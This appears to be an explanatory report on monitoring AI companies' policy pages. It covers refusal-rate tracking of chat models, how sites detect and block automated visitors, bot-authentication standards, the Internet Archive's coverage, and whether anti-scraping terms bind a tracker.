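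AI Watchman prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each text. It also runs the texts through OpenAI's moderation tool, a separate filter that flags harmful content. It runs these tests biweekly and publishes the results by category. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model.

Some results matched what companies had announced. OpenAI had said GPT-5 would refuse less than its earlier models, and it did on almost every topic. Other changes came without an announcement. GPT-4.1's refusals of texts about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by post.

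The coincidence with the Texas bill is suggestive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI made a decision about abortion. A general update to the model could have had the same effect by accident. The numbers are also small. Each of the 52 categories has about 60 texts on average, and at the overall rates a model would refuse only one or two of them. A few extra refusals can therefore look like a sharp rise, so it matters whether the change persists over several rounds.

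A refusal is also not the same as a rule. Anthropic's 2026 usage policy states that triggering an automatic block in its products does not in itself mean that the user has broken the policy. Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article may also differ from refusing to answer a question about the same subject. Dai and colleagues therefore present the unannounced shifts as leads for journalists and other researchers.

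## How websites block automated visits

A tracker can compare only the pages that a server sends it. Site owners use several checks to screen automated visitors, usually aimed at visitors other than policy trackers. Each check relies on different information and leaves a different trace, so an operator who knows the traces can usually tell a refused request from a deleted policy.

### Robots.txt

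A well-behaved program fetches robots.txt from the top level of the site before requesting a company's published framework. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a draft internet standard, explains how the program should read that file.

The file contains groups of rules. A group applies to the crawlers it names or, if it carries an asterisk, to every crawler that no other group names. If one group bars GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, from the whole site, and the asterisk group bars all other crawlers from `/search/`, a tracker called PolicyBot may fetch `/policies/framework.pdf` but GPTBot may not. When two rules overlap, the one with the longer matching path applies. If the paths are equally long, the rule that allows the visit applies. Each host needs its own file, so the rules at `www.example.com` don't cover `trust.example.com`.

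Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so the server will send a disallowed page to any program that requests it, unless another check blocks the request. When tracking software obeys the file and skips a page, the only record of the skip is therefore in the software's own log. Without that record, a disallowed policy will look like an unchanged one.

Companies differ over when robots.txt applies. Anthropic says its crawlers follow it and don't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that test for a human visitor. OpenAI says the file may not apply when a person has asked ChatGPT to open a page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. The article cites data from the vendor TollBit in which that bot reached disallowed pages on more sites than any other bot. The operator of a tracker that runs on a timer could not easily claim the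 same exemption, because no person requests each page.

Few site owners write robots.txt rules specifically for trackers. Zyte's *The State of Web Access* (2026), a scan of 11,100 popular landing pages, found a valid robots.txt file on 75.8% of sites. Only 5.3% of sites had rules naming archive or research crawlers, and 0.7% had rules naming monitoring bots. A tracker is much more likely to fall under an asterisk rule, which covers any bot the file doesn't name.

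### From the connection to the page

The server sees a tracker's network address as soon as the tracker connects. Firewalls compare addresses with records of past abuse, and many treat addresses in data centres as suspicious because spammers and password thieves rent servers there. Most trackers also run on rented servers, so they can look suspicious too. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an address may carry the reputation of its earlier users.

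In *Bypass bot detectors*, an early discussion among Open Terms Archive's developers, LVerneyPEReN (2020) reported that the French shopping sites Rakuten and Leboncoin refused the project's program, and that bot detectors can distinguish a server's address from a home connection's. After more refusals from firewalls, the developers asked two vendors, Imperva and Cloudflare, to let the program through. Neither had replied by April 2023.

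An address also shows roughly where a visitor is. Companies restrict access from some regions because they don't offer a service there, because of local law, or because many attacks come from there. OpenAI's *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* tells users that Cloudflare may block them if they use a VPN, which hides their own address, or if their address is in a "high-risk area".

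Next, the two computers agree on how to encrypt the connection. The tracker's opening message lists the encryption methods and options it supports, and a common scripting tool sends a different list from Chrome's. A server can compare the message with known patterns, a technique called TLS fingerprinting. It is mainly a defence against malware and other unusual programs. Zyte found signs of it on 13.8% of pages. The check happens before the tracker requests a page, so the server may end the connection without sending a response code.

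If the connection succeeds, the tracker sends a request that includes a name, called the user agent. Site owners can block particular names or admit only those they know. Any program can use a false name, so OpenAI publishes its search crawler's name and network addresses, and a site owner can check that a request using that name comes from one of those addresses.

The server may also count requests. Rate limits are meant to stop programs that copy thousands of pages or try thousands of passwords, and a tracker that fetches three pages a day should almost never reach one. The standard reply to a program that exceeds the limit is code 429, "Too Many Requests". Zyte reported rate limits on 22.1% of pages, but 94% of those refused its program after a single request, and nearly 93% of the first refusals carried code 403. Although Zyte classed these as rate limits, a site that refuses the first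 request is probably refusing the program outright, and slowing down won't help with that kind of refusal.

Some servers then test whether the visitor is human. They send a script that examines how the browser draws graphics or how the mouse moves, and use the results to score the visit. A low score brings up a challenge page, which may include a CAPTCHA. Site owners use these tests against fake accounts, automated checkouts and bulk copying, but the tests also catch people with unusual software. Pixel Envy's *Cloudflare Blocking Privacy Focused Users From Accessing Third-Party Websites* quotes a report in The Register that uncommon browsers, uncommon operating systems and requests that don't show which page the visitor came from can all count as suspicious.

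Challenge pages often arrive with status code 403. When one arrives with a 200, the headers may still identify it. Cloudflare adds the header `cf-mitigated: challenge`, so a tracker should save the headers with each file. The tracker can also compare new captures across the whole collection. If the new captures of two unrelated companies' privacy policies have the same text, the tracker has probably saved a challenge page instead of the policies.

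Scripts can keep a tracker from capturing a full page even when the site isn't trying to block it. Zyte classed 40.6% of pages as dependent on JavaScript because running their scripts increased their content by more than half. A tracker that saves such a page too early captures only part of it. On 5 September 2026, ConductAtlas logged a new version of OpenAI's page on its Frontier Governance Framework. The changes were that a "Loading…" notice had disappeared and a message about a browser that couldn't play video had replaced a link. ConductAtlas correctly reported that the framework itself hadn't changed.

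The last barrier is a login or a form that visitors must complete. Companies use these to protect customers' data, control who reads a document, or collect contact details. A program without an account often receives the sign-in page with the success code 200, so it can archive that page, like a challenge page, as if it were the policy.

The table lists the traces, with the likely cause of each and a way to check it.

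| Trace in the log | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Page skipped, no request sent | Robots.txt | The saved copy of robots.txt from that day |
| Connection ends without a code | TLS fingerprinting, or a network fault | Whether other sites failed at the same time |
| 401, or a redirect to a sign-in page | Login | Whether earlier captures were public |
| 403 on every visit | The program's name, address or connection pattern | Whether a person with an ordinary browser can open the page |
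| 403 or 200 with short, unfamiliar text | Challenge page | The headers, and whether other companies' pages gave the same text |
| 429 | Rate limit | How many requests the tracker sent, and any waiting time in the reply |
| 451, or failures from one country only | Regional limit | Where the tracker's server was |
| 200 with almost no text | Page that needs scripts | The raw file |
| 503 | Overloaded server, or sometimes a challenge | Whether the next scheduled visit succeeds |

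These codes don't show who decided to block the tracker. Firewalls usually come with a content delivery network, a service that stores copies of a site around the world to make it load faster. About 62% of the sites in Zyte's scan ran a single vendor's firewall in standard mode. A 403 from an AI company's website may therefore reflect a default setting that nobody at the company has thought about, so it is poor evidence that the company wants to hide its policies.

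Zyte sells scraping services, so it benefits when customers think the web is hard to scrape. It reports that 81.5% of pages have at least one barrier, but also that 92.4% have firewalls. Both can be true only if the first figure leaves out some firewalls, perhaps the 29% whose vendor Zyte couldn't identify. A firewall doesn't necessarily block trackers, and Zyte rates 88% of the pages in the two easiest tiers for its product. Zyte found CAPTCHA software on 21% of technology companies' sites, the closest category to AI companies, and dedicated bot detection on 14%. Those figures are for landing pages, and Zyte warns that many sites have stronger protection on their deeper pages, where policies usually are.

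### Why blocking has grown

In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and instructions for blocking it. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot by the end of that month, up from none. The count rose to 299,000 a month later and 578,000 by November. In September 2026 about 13% of 668,523 sites had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

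Zyte's scan also gives about 13%, but in the company's article on the results, *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, Andrews writes that nearly four in ten top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Asterisk rules, which can block a crawler without naming it, might explain some of the gap. The lower figure is safer to cite for the share of sites that single out AI.

News publishers block far more. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found that 41.3% of the sites it checked disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl is a nonprofit whose public archive of web pages is used in AI training. Researchers also use the archive, so they lose access to the blocked pages there.

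Site owners object to the load on their servers and to AI companies' use of their work without payment. EFF, which opposes many of the proposed remedies, acknowledges that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline, that some sites can't afford upgrades, and that publishers may lose visitors who read an AI summary instead. In mid-2025 Cloudflare reported that crawling for AI training had risen by 65% in six months. GPTBot had visited about 29% of the websites in its data, and Anthropic's ClaudeBot about 19%. These figures come from a company that sells protection against bots, and they don't show how much any one site suffered. Site owners' server logs and hosting bills would be better evidence.

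Many site owners have also concluded that requests in robots.txt don't work. Digiday's *Cloudflare updates robots.txt for the AI era* reports that publishers welcomed a way to state in the file how AI companies may use their pages, but wanted something stronger. Plagiarism Today's *Why I'm Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026) argues that AI crawlers can largely ignore the file without consequences, and that keeping new work out of training would take near-total blocking. This is a reasonable conclusion for an owner who wants to keep work out of training, but near-total blocking also stops policy trackers.

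The largest change came on 1 July 2025, when Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless the site owner gave permission. Previously, it let these crawlers in unless the owner chose to block them. Cloudflare handles traffic for about 20% of the web, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025).

The default isn't aimed at policy trackers, which are not AI crawlers, but the software that identifies AI crawlers can make mistakes. Cloudflare has since given site owners separate controls for search, agent and training crawlers, and a tracker doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. Cloudflare also keeps a list of verified bots, whose operators it has identified. Under the newer controls, a verified bot gets in only if the site allows its category, according to Suganthan in *Cloudflare just changed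 the AI crawler defaults*.

### How Open RSS was caught

Open RSS is a free service that produces feeds of new posts for websites that don't offer their own. It has to visit the sites regularly, much as a tracker does. Its public incident log, *Cloudflare-enabled websites are blocking RSS feed generation*, reports that sites blocked the service when they turned on protection against harmful bots.

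Cloudflare answered requests from Open RSS with a page that only a human could get past, so its feeds stopped receiving new items. Open RSS suspected two settings, one aimed at bots in general and one at AI scrapers. It also found that Cloudflare scored each visit, and that a cookie seemed to make a block last indefinitely. It applied to join Cloudflare's verified bots programme, then had to apply again. After Open RSS published an article about the problem, a Cloudflare employee responded in an online forum, asking feed reader operators to get in touch by email. Open RSS objected to handling the matter privately and asked for a public discussion.

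Cloudflare eventually verified Open RSS, and nearly all its feeds recovered. Open RSS marked the problem as solved but later reopened it because a handful of sites were again sending challenge pages. Those sites' owners had chosen stricter checks, which apply even to verified bots.

The log is one operator's account, and Open RSS could only guess at some of the causes. Still, it shows that verification helps but doesn't guarantee access. Open RSS now puts a notice on any feed that a site is blocking, so readers don't mistake a blocked feed for one with no new posts. Policy archives could add a similar notice to documents they can no longer capture.

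### The dispute over new standards

Two working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, are trying to give site owners better tools for managing automated visits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to both efforts in June 2026. It argues that automated access supports journalism, security research, archives and tools for people with disabilities, and that some proposals would let site owners block all of these uses.

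The AI Preferences group is working on a way for site owners to state how others may use their pages. Under the draft by Illyes and Thomson, an owner could add `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to robots.txt to ask companies not to train AI on the site's pages. The existing allow and disallow rules would still determine which pages a program may fetch, so a tracker that saves policies without training AI on them would lose no access.

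EFF's objection is stronger for other uses. EFF says the group is also considering preferences against using pages to generate AI outputs, and that these signals could become legally binding in some places. Such a preference might cover a tracker that uses a language model to summarise the changes it finds.

The other group, Web Bot Auth, is working on proof of identity. Meunier and Major propose that a bot's operator create a pair of matching keys, keep one secret and publish the other at a web address. The bot signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the sender holds the secret key matching the one published at that address, but not that the sender is honest. The site can then admit, limit or block the bot based on that address. It may reply to an unsigned request with a 403 error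 that asks for a signature.

Signatures that identify bots could help a small tracker build a good reputation without buying its own block of network addresses. EFF accepts that protecting sites from aggressive bots is worthwhile, but it fears that sites will admit only bots on an approved list and charge for a place on it, which would shut out researchers and archivists who can't pay. Site owners could also use the signatures to turn away competitors or dissidents.

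Meunier and Major's draft leaves those decisions to each site, so it neither requires nor prevents a list of approved programs. Site owners can already refuse unknown programs, as Open RSS discovered. Signatures would make such lists more reliable, and probably more common. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which sells bot controls, and Major works for Google, which runs some of the web's most important crawlers. These affiliations help to explain EFF's complaint that companies are building their business models into standards, though they are not an argument against the design.

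*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site distinguish wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender. This would make it harder to single out a critic. Someone would still have to decide which bots are wanted, so the system alone wouldn't answer EFF's objection about payment.

A simpler proposal appeared on 30 October 2026, outside both groups' official drafts. A site owner adds a robots.txt group addressed to `__usage_ai-training`, and companies that support the proposal treat a disallow rule there as an objection to training. Rijo (2026) reported that four companies support it in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google intends to do so early that year. OpenAI aims to follow in the coming months, and Anthropic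 has begun work on it, according to specification.website.

TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that the new robots.txt group doesn't control whether a program may fetch a page. Someone who sees `Disallow: /` beneath it could easily mistake it for a ban on all automated visits. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) identifies voluntary compliance as the weakness for publishers. If publishers come to trust the signal, though, they will have less reason to block programs indiscriminately.

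### AI companies' own policy pages

There is little direct evidence of how AI companies' own sites treat trackers, and much of it concerns pages other than policies.

OpenAI's record on automated access is mixed. It publishes a sitemap, which is a list of its pages for automated visitors to read. In June 2026 the sitemap gave the time its news page last changed and the addresses of versions in other languages. The commercial tracker ConductAtlas was able to capture the Frontier Governance Framework page just after midnight on both 4 and 5 September.

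In an undated forum thread, *OpenAI Documentation sending 403 unauthorized errors to LLMS*, a user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reported a 403 error from OpenAI's developer documentation. Another participant could fetch a page with a script but received only code that a browser would have to run. Nobody in the thread established whether OpenAI had singled out a competitor's tool or a firewall had applied a general rule.

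The robots.txt file on OpenAI's Spinning Up site, which teaches reinforcement learning, allows automated visits to every page. The site's documentation host generated the file automatically, so it isn't evidence of OpenAI's attitude to trackers or of the rules for its policy pages.

Meta's wording is much stricter. A copy of Facebook's robots.txt saved in April 2025 by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, opens with a notice that prohibits automated data collection without Facebook's written permission. The notice may be relevant to terms that Meta publishes on Facebook. It doesn't settle whether automated collection of a safety framework is allowed on another Meta site, which would have its own robots.txt.

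The evidence for the other companies is indirect. Most of Zhu's framework files came from the companies' own sites, so a person with a browser could usually obtain them. ConductAtlas's entry for Google DeepMind is still pending, which might be due to a technical block or something else. Sites that block the Internet Archive create a separate problem, because a tracker may depend on the Archive's copies when its own visits fail.

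Nobody appears to have published a test that used the same program to request every major AI company's policy pages and recorded the responses. Existing trackers could provide much of this data by publishing the response codes in their logs for each company. They could also save each site's robots.txt file on every visit, since companies can change that file without notice too.

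## What the Internet Archive can and cannot supply

Most researchers use the Wayback Machine to find policy versions that predate tracking. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has been building this public collection of saved web pages since 1996. It now holds more than a trillion pages, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*.

Tao and colleagues found copies of OpenAI's privacy policy in the Internet Archive that go back more than two years further than the older of the two generative AI collections. Zhu also used the Wayback Machine but could not retrieve three versions of safety frameworks known to have existed. Willison (2024) linked to the Archive's 8 October 2024 copy of Anthropic's page on its models.

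The Archive's copies are useful even to a tracker that saves its own. A company might accuse a campaign group of altering a saved page, but the accusation is hard to sustain if the Archive, which has no part in the dispute, has the same text.

The Internet Archive may not have a copy of a given page, however. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were offline a decade later. According to the Internet Archive, one of its data scientists found that the Wayback Machine had preserved only about 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's study. A well-known AI company's policies are probably more likely to have been saved, because many other sites link to them.

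### How pages get into the collection

Most copies come from crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine* explains that crawls tend to find sites that many others link to. They miss pages that nothing links to, pages behind a password and pages blocked by robots.txt. An archived page may not work properly if its scripts have to contact the company's server.

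Crawls don't follow a fixed schedule. Wikipedia's *Wayback Machine* describes a broad crawl that ran from January 2015 to July 2016 and saved each site on its list once. Several crawls can run at the same time, so the Internet Archive may capture a policy twice in one week and then not again for months.

Anyone can also add a page through Save Page Now, an online form. It saves one page once, without the pages it links to, and doesn't add the page to future crawls. Someone who submits the web page for a safety framework therefore has to submit the PDF separately. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how to submit many addresses in a Google Sheet. For each one, the service fills in a status code, the address of the new copy and whether the Archive already had the page. Institutions can pay for Archive-It to capture the sites they choose on a schedule they set, according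 to the Internet Archive's *Save Pages in the Wayback Machine*.

Submitting the same page every day may be unwise. Archiveteam's volunteer-compiled list of time exclusions includes a site that partly disappeared from the Wayback Machine after someone had been submitting it daily. It is better to submit a policy when the tracker detects a new version, before the company can replace it.

### How to read a capture

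The address of each capture contains fourteen digits that give the year, month, day, hour, minute and second of the visit, so 20000229123340 means 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40. The times are in UTC, so the date can differ from the local one. At 02:00 UTC on Saturday 17 October 2026, for example, it is still Friday evening in California, which matters for the disputed date of Meta's revised commercial terms.

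The timestamp in an Internet Archive URL doesn't show when the company edited the page, so a tracker should report the dates of the last capture with the old wording and the first capture with the new wording.

The Wayback Machine's calendar marks captures with coloured dots according to the server's reply. The table shows what each colour can mean for a policy page.

| Dot | Server's reply | What it can mean |
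|---|---|---|
| Blue | Success | The policy, or an error or challenge page that the server sent with a success code |
| Green | Redirect | The company moved the page, or sent the crawler to a sign-in page |
| Orange | Client error | The company deleted the page, or the server refused the crawler |
| Red | Server error | The server had a fault, which is no evidence about the policy |

An orange dot can mean a deletion or a refusal, so a researcher needs to look up the exact code before reporting that a policy disappeared. Blue dots need checking too. Tao and colleagues checked every file they downloaded from the Archive and discarded the failed captures.

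A link in an archived page can open a version of the linked page from a different date. If the Archive has no copy from the same date, it shows the nearest one, and if it has no copy at all, it may show the live page. Suppose a reader opens a company's framework page as it was in February and clicks through to the PDF. If the company replaced the PDF in March without changing its address, and the nearest copy is from April, the reader will see the new text and may quote it as February's. The reader can catch the mistake by checking the capture date in the archived PDF's URL.

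An archived page can combine material from different dates, because a browser assembles it from many files that the crawler may not have fetched together. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) reported many archived pages whose parts were captured more than a year apart. Such a gap matters only if a file changed during it. A logo saved a year late may be the same logo, but a file can also change in the seconds between two requests.

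For most policies, the mixture of capture dates affects only pictures and layout because the text is in the main file. But some sites load the text from a separate file with its own capture date, which is the date to cite.

### Captures as evidence in court

American courts often accept copies from the Wayback Machine, but they differ on how much proof they require. In a case described by the State Bar of Michigan, a federal court took judicial notice of what the Archive showed about the parties' past websites. Judicial notice means a judge accepts a fact without formal proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Other courts want further authentication, such as an affidavit (a sworn written statement).

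The Internet Archive provides affidavits but would prefer not to. In a 2013 copy of its policy on legal requests, it says that it is "not in the business of" authenticating pages and that an affidavit may not be necessary. It urges lawyers to ask for judicial notice or to get the other side to accept the copy as genuine, according to LexisNexis (2019). At the time, an affidavit cost $250, plus $20 or $30 for each address and $100 for a notary. A notarised affidavit covering copies from before and after a change would have cost $390 to $410. Though a small expense in a lawsuit, this would be expensive for a volunteer tracker that wants to certify every change.

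Courts accept these affidavits at least some of the time. Austin, who writes about electronic evidence, reported in February 2023 that a judge had refused to strike one from the trial exhibits. But an affidavit can show only what the Archive's crawler received from an address at a given time. A user in another country may have seen different terms, and proving which version that user agreed to would require the company's own records.

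Trackers should expect similar questions about their own copies. Besides the raw files, hashes and logs of failed visits, they should keep dated versions of their software and settings, so that years later they can show how the system worked on the day it made a given copy. They should also name a person who is ready to explain this under oath.

Hashes are more convincing if someone outside the tracker received them when they were made. A small tracker could email its list of new hashes to a university library every week.

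### Why news publishers block the Archive

In January 2026 Nieman Lab reported that 241 news sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of four crawlers associated with the Archive. Its reporters had searched the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites, using a database kept by the journalist Ben Welsh. Most of the 241 belonged to USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes Nieman Lab's original figure for the company's share as 87%. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) gives the share as about 80%.

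The company's sites made up 18% of the database, or about 210 sites. Only 3% to 5% of the remaining sites disallowed an Archive crawler, so the January total mostly reflected that company's decision.

By 20 May, Deck and Tameez had found 382 such sites in ten countries. Of these, 342 were local, and many belonged to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States. Some of the increase may be due to a wider search, since the reporters had checked some sites outside Welsh's database and added Heritrix, another of the Archive's crawlers, to the names they looked for.

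Some of the rules may have no effect. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use crawlers called "ia_archiver", "ia_archiverbot" or "ia_archiver-web.archive.org". The reporters still counted sites that disallowed the last of these, because the publishers evidently meant to keep the Archive out. The Next Web cites a separate count by Originality AI, a company that detects AI-written text, of 23 major publications that block "ia_archiverbot", which doesn't affect the Archive if Graham is right.

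Other measures do restrict the Archive. Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in August 2025 over concerns about AI similar to the publishers' (Lozo, 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*). Late that year, the New York Times began what Graham calls a "hard block", refusing the Archive's crawlers outright. The Des Moines Register, one of USA Today Co.'s newspapers, is excluded from the Wayback Machine, so readers can't see older captures of its pages either. The Guardian limited the Archive's access without ending it.

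The publishers are restricting the Archive's access mainly because AI companies can take their articles from it without permission or payment. Robert Hahn, The Guardian's head of business affairs, was most concerned about the Archive's API, which a program could use to collect articles in bulk. He considered the Wayback Machine "less risky", according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. Macquarie University's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI* (2026) notes that publishers also want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies and stop readers from getting around paywalls.

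Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that these concerns were "understandable, but unfounded". Graham wrote that the Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for new patterns of scraping. EFF argues that blocking nonprofit archivists is the wrong response, whatever the courts decide about AI training.

The Next Web cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Archive in major AI training datasets, so calling publishers' concerns "unfounded" goes too far. However, Deck said in an interview that no publisher could point to direct evidence that an AI company had already taken its content from the Wayback Machine. The Archive's controls may have made taking content harder since the analysis, but outsiders have little way of measuring how well they work.

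Some publishers now disallow every bot they have not approved, so an archive needs their approval even if they were only worried about AI companies. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reported on 24 November that Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, changed its sites' robots.txt files in May to disallow every bot not on an approved list. The Journal's list has more than sixty bots. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now disallow bots by default.

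### AI companies' policies and removal on request

The sites in these reports are news sites and forums. Nobody appears to have reported that a major AI company blocks the Archive from its policy pages. Tao and colleagues collected privacy policies from the Archive up to August 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The Archive may no longer be able to reach those pages, but anyone can check by searching the Wayback Machine for recent captures of each policy.

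The news blocks affect policy tracking less. Trackers often rely on press reports for what a company's spokesperson said about a change, and publishers can edit or delete those reports.

An AI company could also ask the Archive to remove old copies of its policies. Site owners have to give the URLs, the period they want excluded and the period during which they controlled the site. Staff review each request and don't guarantee that they will grant it. When they exclude a whole site, the Wayback Machine displays a message saying so. Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* reports that when they exclude only a certain period, the captures from that period are missing and no message appears. A reader could easily mistake the gap for a time when no crawler visited the site.

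Judis, a web developer, found that the software company Deno's site was excluded, and reported that the volunteers' list had about 3,800 sites. The list includes only exclusions that someone has noticed, so a company's absence from it is weak evidence that all its captures remain. Exclusions can also end. Archiveteam's list of former exclusions shows that xenu.net, the earliest known case, was available again by February 2024.

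A Wayback Machine link can stop working after a tracker has cited it, so the tracker should download every capture it relies on.

A breach exposed 31 million Internet Archive accounts in October 2024, Austin reported. Record companies sued the Archive for $621 million over its collection of old recordings and settled in September 2025, according to LIMSWiki's *Internet Archive*. Neither case concerned saved web pages, but a large enough loss could affect everything the Archive runs. If it stopped saving pages, a tracker like eric-mc2's, which takes its copies from the Archive, would have nothing new to compare.

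Keeping a second copy in an archive run by a different institution reduces this risk. Archive-It doesn't qualify, since it belongs to the Internet Archive. The UK Government Web Archive is independent but covers government sites, so it would be little help with an AI company's usage policy. Perma, listed in Archivarix's *Browse the archive catalog*, is more suitable. It preserves web pages cited in court documents and academic papers.

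## Whether terms that forbid scraping bind a tracker

The Internet Archive's copies are patchy, so a tracker also has to visit the companies' own sites, many of which have terms that restrict automated visits. No company appears to have sued a policy tracker over such terms, so whether the terms bind a tracker has to be judged from cases about other data, such as airfares, social media posts and job profiles.

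In the United States, whether terms that forbid scraping bind a tracker is mostly a matter of state contract law. A company suing in California would have to show that it had a contract with the tracker, that it kept its side of the contract, that the tracker broke a term, and that the breach caused it a loss. The tracker could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the claim. Many of the rulings come from trial judges in Northern California, whose decisions don't bind other judges. Rulings by the federal appeals courts, called circuits, carry more weight. The Ninth Circuit covers California, and the Second covers New York.

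### What the companies' terms forbid

Companies revise these clauses, so a tracker should check the version in force on the day it visits. The table gives the date of each text.

| Terms | What they forbid | Public policy page, no account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Extracting data or output automatically; getting round rate limits or other restrictions | Arguably covered |
| Anthropic, consumer terms, 2025 | Crawling, scraping or harvesting data; access by bot or script without an API key or explicit permission | Arguably covered |
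| Google, May 2024 | Automated access that goes against instructions such as robots.txt | Covered only if robots.txt disallows the page |
| X, September 2023 | Scraping in any form and for any purpose without written consent | Covered only on sites that link to X's terms |
| Meta, January 2025 | Collecting data from its products by automated means without permission, whether or not the visitor is logged in | Covered on Facebook; unclear for Meta's corporate sites |

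OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these terms for people who use their products, but both define their services to include associated websites, so the terms, read literally, cover the page where the policy appears. OpenAI gives automatic extraction as an example of illegal, harmful or abusive activity, so a nonprofit could argue that the clause isn't meant to cover saving a public policy. Anthropic allows automated access that it has explicitly permitted, and a tracker could argue that a robots.txt file allowing access to the page counts as such permission. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither seems to have come before a court.

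Google's clause is the easiest to obey. A tracker that follows robots.txt doesn't break it.

X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI, has the broadest ban. According to *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, a Northern District of California case, X's terms cover websites and apps "that link to these Terms". They would apply to an announcement that xAI posts on X, but not to a safety framework on xAI's own site unless that site links to them. A tracker that saves the framework also needs to check xAI's separate consumer terms for its chatbot Grok.

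The word "scraping" can be unclear. Twitter's June 2022 terms, quoted in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024), allowed crawling in line with robots.txt but prohibited scraping without consent, and didn't define scraping. Courts usually take it to mean extracting data from a site and copying it into a structured form. A tracker's operator might describe saving whole pages as crawling, but that would be harder to defend once the software had extracted the text, split it into clauses and stored each one in a database.

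### Whether the tracker agreed to the terms

Courts nearly always find a contract when a user has clicked to accept terms. Browsewrap terms, which treat use of the site as acceptance, are harder to enforce, and the outcome depends mainly on whether the visitor knew about them.

In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a customer sued the bookseller for cancelling his order for two tablets. The company invoked an arbitration clause in its terms, which it linked at the bottom of every page. The Ninth Circuit held that the link alone didn't bind him, even though it was close to the buttons he had to click to check out. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the same court set out a test for when terms bind visitors who don't actually know of them. The site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the visitor must do something, such as clicking a button, that clearly shows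 agreement.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, ruled similarly in *Valiente v. Nexgen Global* in November 2025. It held that terms linked at the bottom of a web page did not bind a consumer under either California or Florida law, according to the National Law Review (2025). The company had argued that the layout would lead a reasonable consumer to the "Terms of Use" link (Eleventh Circuit, 2025).

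The court went further on 1 May 2026, in *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC*. Zeus Networks wanted to hold Roger Tejon to an arbitration agreement in the terms linked from its subscription page. Kidd (2026), writing for a divided panel, refused because the link wasn't conspicuous enough. Judge Branch dissented, pointing out that the link was underlined, sat directly beneath the buttons and stood out in light grey against a black background. *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that neither side cited any evidence of what a reasonable consumer would notice.

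Other rulings in 2026 show how much a page's design affects whether its terms bind users. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) contrasts *Tejon* with *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, in which the Sixth Circuit enforced an arbitration clause against a consumer. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, decided on 29 May, a Pennsylvania trial judge reached a result somewhere between the two.

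All of these consumers wanted to escape arbitration and could plausibly say they had never noticed the terms. A policy tracker is in a much worse position because its job is to read terms. If it saves OpenAI's terms of use every night and publishes a diff of the clause on extracting data, it can hardly deny knowing about the clause. *Tejon* wouldn't help the tracker, because the parties there argued about whether the link gave enough notice, and under the Florida rule quoted on FindLaw, browsewrap terms also bind a buyer who has "actual knowledge" of them.

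The leading case on knowledge of the terms is *Register.com v. Verio*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2004. Register.com sold domain names and ran a public service for looking up who owned them. Verio, which sold web services, used a program to query the service every day to find new customers. Each reply came with terms restricting use of the data for marketing. Verio argued that it saw the terms only after receiving the data. The court thought this might excuse a first visit, but not daily visits by a company that admitted knowing the terms. It compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only on the way out.

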